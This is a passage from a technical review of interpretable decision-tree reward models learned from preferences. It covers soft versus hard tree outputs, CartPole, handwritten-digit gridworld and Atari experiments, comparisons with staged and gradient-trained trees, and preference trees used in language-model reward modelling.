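Kalra and Brown tried two ways of setting a leaf's reward. With a multi-class leaf, the designer supplies a list of allowed rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the leaf learns a probability for each. With an interpolation leaf, the designer supplies only a minimum and a maximum, and the leaf learns a point between them.

Under soft output, a multi-class leaf gives the average of the allowed rewards, weighted by their probabilities. If its probabilities for 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, it gives a reward of 2. Under hard output, it gives its most probable reward, which is 3. An interpolation leaf gives the same reward under both, so in a tree with interpolation leaves, hard output changes only the choice of leaf.

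Both kinds keep the rewards within a fixed range, which prevents the runaway growth that error-free labels cause in separate return estimates. With rewards between 0 and 1, the returns of two 20-step trajectories can never differ by more than 20, however consistent the labels are.

### Why soft output helps the agent and hard output helps the reader

In the example, when an agent moves from a distance of 9 to a distance of 6, its soft reward rises from 0.02 to 0.27, while its hard reward stays at 0 until it crosses 5. The agent can therefore learn from soft rewards as it gets closer, without first having to cross the boundary by chance as it must with hard rewards. Kalra and Brown suspect that hard rewards were too sparse in their more complex tasks.

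A second disadvantage of hard output is that training never used it, so a tree that learned the right order with soft rewards can reverse that order when the designer switches to hard ones. Suppose trajectory X spends four steps at a distance of 4.9, while Y spends three steps at 1 and one at 9. The soft returns are 2.10 for X and 2.96 for Y, but the hard returns are 4 for X and 3 for Y.

Hard output lets a reader attribute a reward to one leaf. Soft output mixes all the leaves, so explaining one reward in a tree of depth 4 means adding up 16 contributions.

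Kalra and Brown's hard output uses the leaf with the highest overall probability, which isn't always the leaf reached by taking the likelier branch at each test. Suppose the first test sends a step left with probability 0.6, and the next test on that side divides it evenly. The two left leaves then have probabilities of 0.3 each. If the test on the right sends 90% of the remaining 0.4 to one leaf, that leaf has a probability of 0.36 and is chosen, although the first test favoured the left.

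### A missing limit in CartPole

In CartPole, the true reward was 1 for each step in which the pole leaned by no more than 12 degrees and the cart stayed within 2.4 of the centre of the track, and 0 otherwise. Kalra and Brown recorded a cart moving at random for 200 steps per run. They kept recording after the pole fell, because stopping there would have given away information about the true reward. A program then labelled 2,000 training pairs of 20-step recordings.

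The tree had three tests and four multi-class leaves with allowed rewards of 0 and 1. For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network with two layers of 16 units on the same labels. They then trained agents on each learned reward in two settings. The cart started within 0.05 of the centre in the first, as in the recordings, and between 2.35 and 2.45 in the second, at the edge of the permitted range. The table gives the average true return over ten repeats, out of a maximum of 200.

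| Starting position | Tree, soft | Tree, hard | Neural network | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| At the edge | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 | 172.0 |

From the centre, the tree's agents did as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network's lower average comes largely from three of its ten agents, which seem to have forgotten what they had learned. From the edge, all the learned rewards failed. The network's apparent lead there comes from a few unusual runs, since the middle half of its results averaged only 8.8.

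The cause was visible in the tree before any agent had trained on it. The tree had only two inputs, cart position and pole angle, so Kalra and Brown could draw each test as a map of the plane, coloured by the probability of taking the left branch. The colours changed mainly with the angle, and no boundary on the maps matched the requirement that the cart stay within 2.4 units of the centre. That limit mattered little in recordings where the pole fell first. Kalra and Brown call such a hidden fault "silent misalignment", by analogy with a software bug that produces no error message.

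The tree may also have been too small to express the true reward. If its three tests were simple linear ones, each splits the plane with one straight line, and each leaf is bounded by at most two lines. Two parallel lines can enclose the permitted angles, but enclosing the permitted cart positions as well takes four. Such a tree could not have learned both limits, even from better recordings. The neural network had no such restriction and still failed from the edge, which suggests that the recordings were also part of the problem.

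### Rewards from handwritten digits

The gridworlds test whether soft trees can learn from images. Each square shows a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection, and the digit's value is the true reward for being on that square. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and each move succeeds 80% of the time. The learner is given only the 784 pixel brightnesses for each square and the preferences between paths.

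Kalra and Brown used one test for a grid with the digits 0 and 1, three tests for the digits 0 to 3, and 15 tests for all ten digits. The table gives the agents' returns as a percentage of the best possible return.

| Digits | Multi-class leaves, soft | Multi-class leaves, hard | Interpolation leaves, soft | Interpolation leaves, hard | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 92.4 | 82.3 | 100.0 | 100 | 98.2 |
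| 0–3 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| 0–9 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 97.3 | 92.9 | 97.7 |

Random movement earned about 8%. With interpolation leaves and soft output, the trees came within 1.5 percentage points of the network on both larger grids. Hard output lowered the returns by about three points on the digits 0 to 3 and by more than four on all ten. It reduced the accuracy of preference predictions more, from 90.8% to 81.8% on 25,000 new pairs from the ten-digit grid. The network's accuracy was 92.4%.

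Multi-class leaves did much worse on the larger grids, even though the designer had supplied the correct rewards. With the digits 0 to 3, the most probable reward in every leaf was either 0 or 3. The soft value of such a leaf can lie anywhere between 0 and 3, as it can in an interpolation leaf, so the training caused the failure, rather than a limit on the values the leaves can represent. Kalra and Brown tried several remedies, including a penalty that makes the tests divide the images more evenly, but this penalty made the tests much harder to interpret.

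With interpolation leaves, the tree for the digits 0 to 3 is easy to follow. Kalra and Brown started from a blank image, switched on one pixel at a time and recorded how the probability of going left changed. The resulting pictures resemble digits. The first test separates 1 and 2 from 0 and 3, the second tells 1 from 2 by the 1's vertical stroke, and the third tells 0 from 3. These tests are as readable as those of a tree trained on the digits' actual labels instead of preferences.

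Kalra and Brown admit, however, that it is hard to interpret exactly how the ten-digit tree sorts the digits, even though they chose its size and knew the correct answer for every image. Some of its tests seem to separate upright strokes from curves.

### Missing bricks and yellow flashes

The Atari experiments used Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and Beam Rider, where the player shoots enemy ships. Each input consists of four video frames of 84 by 84 pixels. The trees had three tests and interpolation leaves that output rewards between 0 and 1, and they learned from an existing set of preferences. The experiments compared them with T-REX, a deep network designed for the same data.

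In the first trees, some leaves were out of reach because a test sent everything the same way. Kalra and Brown retrained the trees with the penalty for uneven tests. If $\alpha_i$ is the average probability of going left at test $i$, giving more weight to inputs that are likely to reach it, the penalty is

$$-\lambda\sum_i \left(\tfrac12\log\alpha_i+\tfrac12\log(1-\alpha_i)\right),$$

which is lowest when every test divides its inputs in half. The table gives the average game score over ten repeats, with the average of the middle half in brackets.

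| Reward | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft | 20.2 (12.8) | 237.2 (94.9) |
| Tree, hard | 50.0 (16.6) | 189.4 (64.1) |
| Tree with penalty, soft | 83.5 (29.3) | 39.9 (30.2) |
| Tree with penalty, hard | 51.5 (15.0) | 107.6 (7.6) |
| T-REX | 58.3 (48.9) | 323.1 (254.9) |

The network beat every tree in both games on the more robust figures in brackets. The highest-scoring tree in each game used soft output, and Kalra and Brown conclude that soft output gives the best agents. But hard output had the higher average with the other penalty setting, and scores varied greatly between runs, so these results are weak evidence for either kind of output.

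The penalty helped in Breakout but hurt in Beam Rider, possibly because it discourages tests for rare events. If 5% of the frames showed a ship being hit, a perfect test for hits would send 5% of its inputs down one branch and incur more than twice the penalty of an even split.

To interpret these trees, Kalra and Brown sorted game screens by each screen's probability of going left at each test and looked at the two extremes. In Breakout, the tree rewarded screens with many missing bricks. Kalra and Brown found no sign that it detected the ball hitting a brick, which scores points.

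In Beam Rider, one test gave a reward of 1 when a shot was about to hit an enemy and 0 when it had just hit. A yellow flash marks a hit, but the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and the tree seems to have treated the two flashes alike. Agents trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without firing. Agents trained with T-REX did the same, but nobody could have seen the reason in its network beforehand.

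This is a good argument for readable rewards, though it rests on the researchers' own interpretation of a few screens. They knew how each game awards points, and they did not ask anyone else to find the faults.

### Hand-made features against mixed tests

Kalra and Brown object that the staged method is complex, can't be trained with a single loss, needs hand-made features and can't scale to images. Bewley and colleagues reject gradient-trained trees because tests that mix many features are hard to interpret. The example they cite is a 1999 method rather than Kalra and Brown's, so neither side has answered the other in detail.

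Kalra and Brown are right about images. A hard test on one feature would compare a single pixel's brightness with a threshold, which reveals almost nothing about the digit shown. A mixed test on 784 pixels can be readable because its weights form a picture.

In the aircraft tasks, however, a tree with 15 soft tests on the 30 features would have 450 weights, which combine altitudes, angles and speeds and don't form a picture. A staged tree with 15 tests has 15 features and 15 thresholds.

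Two of Kalra and Brown's other complaints about the staged method are weaker. They write that it requires people to craft features for each test, but engineers supplied one list of 30 features for all three aircraft tasks, and the procedure chose among them. They also criticise it for regrowing the tree after each update, but Bewley and colleagues did this to avoid lock-in to early labels. Kalra and Brown trained each tree once on a fixed set of labels, so their experiments don't show whether a soft tree would have the same problem.

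Mixed tests can also be meaningful in themselves. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), the tests decide when to maintain a bridge. Engineers already summarise a bridge's condition in a health index, a weighted combination of measurements, so a threshold on such a combination resembles a rule they know.

No published study appears to compare the two methods on the same task. Kalra and Brown compared their trees with neural networks, the true reward and, on the grids, random behaviour. Bewley and colleagues compared theirs with a neural network and with their own earlier criterion. CartPole would suit a first comparison, since a tree with four single-feature tests and five leaves could represent its true reward exactly.

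The closest evidence comes from policy trees, which pick the agent's actions. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained soft trees and then made their tests hard. These trees earned up to seven times the average reward of a conventionally grown decision tree. This shows that gradient training can find good hard trees, but the comparison was with a conventional policy tree, not a staged reward tree. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) groups both kinds of reward tree together, warns that readable forms can reduce performance, and instead explains the reward after training.

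### Gradient training with simpler tests

Trees trained by gradient descent do not have to mix several features in each test. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis, describes GradTree, which learns hard trees with one feature per test. GradTree uses a straight-through estimator, so the tree makes hard decisions when it produces its output, but training computes gradients as if the decisions were smooth. The thesis extends this method to policies in reinforcement learning.

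If GradTree also worked for rewards, designers could train a tree on preference labels with one loss and still get the tests that Bewley and colleagues want. The tree would produce the same hard output in training and in use, which would remove the mismatch in Kalra and Brown's trees. But the reward would still be constant within each leaf, and people would still need to be able to understand the features.

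*Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (October 2026) keeps the mixed tests but adds a penalty that pushes each one to rely on fewer features. The evidence so far comes from two random seeds. Planned future work includes a study of whether people understand the resulting trees faster.

Training all the tests at once is difficult because a change near the top of the tree alters which inputs reach every test below. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) reports that this made full soft trees unstable to train. Its method instead builds the tree step by step and lets some branches grow deeper than others. With enough tests, these trees copied the target policy more closely than full trees of the same size. Growing a tree in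 steps, which Kalra and Brown had avoided, may therefore be useful even when gradient descent sets the tests.

### Trees that compare language-model answers

Researchers have also used decision trees in training chatbots. This setting is simpler because people compare two answers to the same prompt and rate each answer as a whole, so there is no need to divide credit among timesteps.

Li (2025) used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Li subtracted one answer's ratings from the other's in each pair, then grew trees on the five differences. Each leaf gives the share of its training pairs in which people preferred the first answer. Li grew the trees by greedy splitting, not gradient descent, and limited them to three levels of tests after a check on separate data.

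Li grew similar trees for the preferences of language models. 34 models judged up to 2,448 pairs, each shown in both orders, and Li kept only the preferences that did not change with the order. Thirteen models were consistent on fewer than half the pairs, and Li dropped the models that were consistent on fewer than 20%. The trees for people and for GPT-4o both tested helpfulness first, then correctness and coherence. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, tested verbosity first.

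To turn this into a reward model, Li retrained the last layer of an existing neural reward model with 27 billion parameters to predict the five ratings. A three-level tree then predicted people's preferences from the differences between the predicted ratings. In January 2025 this model led RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, with 95.4 points against 94.3 for the original. A smaller version improved from 93.1 to 94.5. Li introduced the training on ratings and the tree together, so the scores don't show how much the tree contributed.

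Strictly speaking, Li's tree is not a reward tree, because it scores pairs of answers rather than single answers. Its preferences can also form a cycle, for example if the tree prefers the more helpful answer when the difference in helpfulness exceeds 0.5, and the more correct one otherwise.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0 | 1 |
| Y | 2.6 | 2 |
| Z | 2.2 | 3 |

This tree ranks Y above X and Z above Y because the higher-ranked answer is more correct in each case, but it ranks X above Z because X is more helpful. No assignment of one reward to each answer can reproduce this cycle. Quadt and colleagues' objection to trees that learn from differences also applies here.

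The tree also makes only the last step readable. A reader can see that the tree ranked an answer with a predicted helpfulness of 2.9 above one with 2.4, but the neural network that produced those numbers is as opaque as before. Helpfulness here means the overall helpfulness of an answer, so finding that people prefer the more helpful answer reveals little about their reasons.

This matters for Li's conclusion that people depend very little on verbosity. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (October 2026), answer length had the strongest link with people's ratings of any feature examined. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings.

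The two findings may be compatible. HelpSteer2's verbosity rating measures detail relative to what the prompt asked for, not length. And if people find longer answers more helpful, a tree that tests helpfulness first captures much of the effect of length before any test of verbosity.
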